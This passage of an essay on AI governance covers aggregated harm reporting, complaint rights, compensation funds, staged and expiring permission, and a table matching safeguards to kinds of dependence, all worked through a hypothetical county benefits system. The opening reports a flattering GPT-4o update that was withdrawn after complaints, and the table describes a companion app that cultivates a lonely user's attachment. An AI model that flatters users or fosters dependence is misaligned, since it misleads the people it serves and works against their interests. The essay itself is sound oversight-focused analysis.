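Users complained online about a flattering update to GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it. The flattery affected many kinds of users and made for funny posts, but a fault that affects only people with several jobs is much less likely to go viral. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should have a better way to report problems.

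Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people who use an AI system or are affected by it would report specific experiences. An administrator would combine the reports to look for patterns, and some patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The US government already collects reports of harm after vaccination in this way and investigates side effects that appear unusually often. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

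Aggregated reports can fill gaps in disclosure by revealing faults that nobody knew about at launch. In the earlier example, the benefits system wrongly returns 300 claims from the 1,000 people with several jobs and 500 from the other 39,000. If one in ten of the people affected files a report, the office receives 30 reports from the first group and 50 from the second. That is 30 reports per 1,000 people with several jobs, compared with about 1.3 per 1,000 for everyone else. Someone reading the reports one at a time might miss this difference, because most of them come from the larger group.

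The pattern would still be visible if people with several jobs were half as likely to report an error, since they would file 15 reports per 1,000. The pattern would disappear if these people didn't know where to report or feared losing their benefits. To calculate these rates, the administrator also needs to know how many people are in each group. Organised groups might file false reports, so the administrator should investigate a cluster before treating it as proof of a fault.

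Most of the running costs pay for staff to read and investigate reports. The office wastes that money if it never acts on the reports. It should decide in advance what pattern of reports will trigger a check and who can stop the system. A reviewer can then count how often reports have led to a change and how long it took.

### Getting one person's money back

A report may improve the system for later claimants without helping a current claimant pay this month's rent. She needs a right to complain to someone who can correct the decision on her claim before she loses money. The AI Act lets people complain to a market regulator, but the regulator doesn't have to decide an individual's benefit claim.

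A complaint process is of little use unless staff examine the original evidence, although this costs more. As the sub-postmasters found, someone who presumes that the computer is right may never look for its mistake. A reviewer can check whether complaints are decided before the rent is due, and have an independent caseworker decide a sample of rejected complaints again.

Compensation covers losses that happen before an error is corrected. The US has run a no-fault compensation programme for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose. People don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An AI fund could work similarly, with providers or deployers paying a small charge for each decision.

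Suppose the benefits system wrongly returns 40 of its 2,000 monthly claims and each mistake causes a $50 late fee. A compensation fund that collected $1 per claim would cover the losses. But if a bad update wrongly rejected 200 claims and each person lost $500, the fund would need $100,000, more than four years of contributions. It would need insurance or a government guarantee for failures that affect many people at once.

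A compensation fund can also leave a provider with little financial reason to fix errors if the provider pays the same charge however many people its system harms. Rising payouts without any repairs are a sign of this problem. To avoid it, the charge could rise with the error rate. The fund should never replace the power to stop a harmful system.

### Permission in stages

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is often a social experiment, because people can learn about some of its risks only by using it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he lists 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. Some of them limit harm by requiring that there be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and that the people in charge monitor the results, scale up gradually, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able to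 stop the experiment.

Several of van de Poel's conditions give the people affected by an experiment some control over it. These people should be informed and able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Van de Poel also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

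The benefits system breaks several of these conditions. Claimants can't withdraw, many are vulnerable, and the county made the system hard to abandon when it let its caseworkers go. A sceptic might also object that the word "experiment" makes it sound acceptable to test software on people who need their rent money. The first condition partly answers this objection by requiring the office to learn as much as it can from old claims before it tries the system on new ones.

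The county could then start with 400 volunteers, move to 4,000 and only later offer the system to all 40,000 claimants. Suppose a serious error affects one claimant in 1,000. It would have a 67% chance of affecting none of the first 400, but only about a 2% chance of affecting none of 4,000. The second stage would probably expose the error after it had harmed about four people, rather than about 40 at full scale. A staged rollout takes time, and it will miss the error if volunteers differ from other claimants or if nobody checks the results.

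Permission can also expire. Some medicines in the EU have a conditional authorisation that lasts a year, and the company must keep supplying data to renew it. The county council could authorise the benefits system for two years and require a new vote before it continues. This partly solves the problem of authorising a system that later changes, because somebody has to approve its current version.

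Before the vote, the council should see the auditor's findings, the results of the latest drill, and the pattern of reports and complaints. A citizens' assembly could advise the council. The review costs money, and a provider may charge more if it isn't sure of a renewal.

Renewal becomes a formality once the county can't manage without the system. A reviewer should be suspicious if the office signs the next contract before the vote, or if nobody can say what would happen after a refusal. The original permission should include a plan for winding the system down. If the council refuses to renew, the office could stop adding new claimants and move existing ones to caseworkers over six months, giving them the notice and support they would be owed in any other withdrawal.

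### Matching mechanisms to the dependence

This table gives a minimum for common types of dependence. People who face greater harm, or who have less chance of leaving, need more.

| Type of dependence | Example | Minimum mechanisms | A sign that they are failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and easy to replace | A firm with several bookkeeping services to choose from | Data it can take elsewhere, clear switching terms | Nobody has tried the exported data in another service |
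| Chosen but hard to leave | A bank whose payment checks depend on one provider | A tested exit plan, a substitute with reserved capacity | The plan names a substitute that runs on the same model |
| Imposed for an essential service | A claimant who can apply only through the benefits system | A human alternative, a tested backup, quick complaints, aggregated reports, compensation, permission that expires | Claimants who refuse wait much longer |
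| Arising by drift | A caseworker who can meet her quota only with AI summaries | A named person who must approve continued use, regular drills, a quota that staff can meet without AI | Nobody knows when the office began to rely on it |
| Cultivated by the provider | A lonely man attached to a companion app | Outside complaints and reporting, access to his history, help from a person if he leaves | Leaving means dealing only with the app that wants him to stay |
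| Impossible to refuse without endangering others | Hospital patients and staff who rely on a sepsis monitor | Staged authorisation, staff who keep their skills, aggregated reports, compensation | The hospital expands the system before checking its errors |

A county that can't pay for everything at once should begin with the human alternative and a tested backup, since it can use the same caseworkers for both. It should hire them while the old staff are still there to train them.
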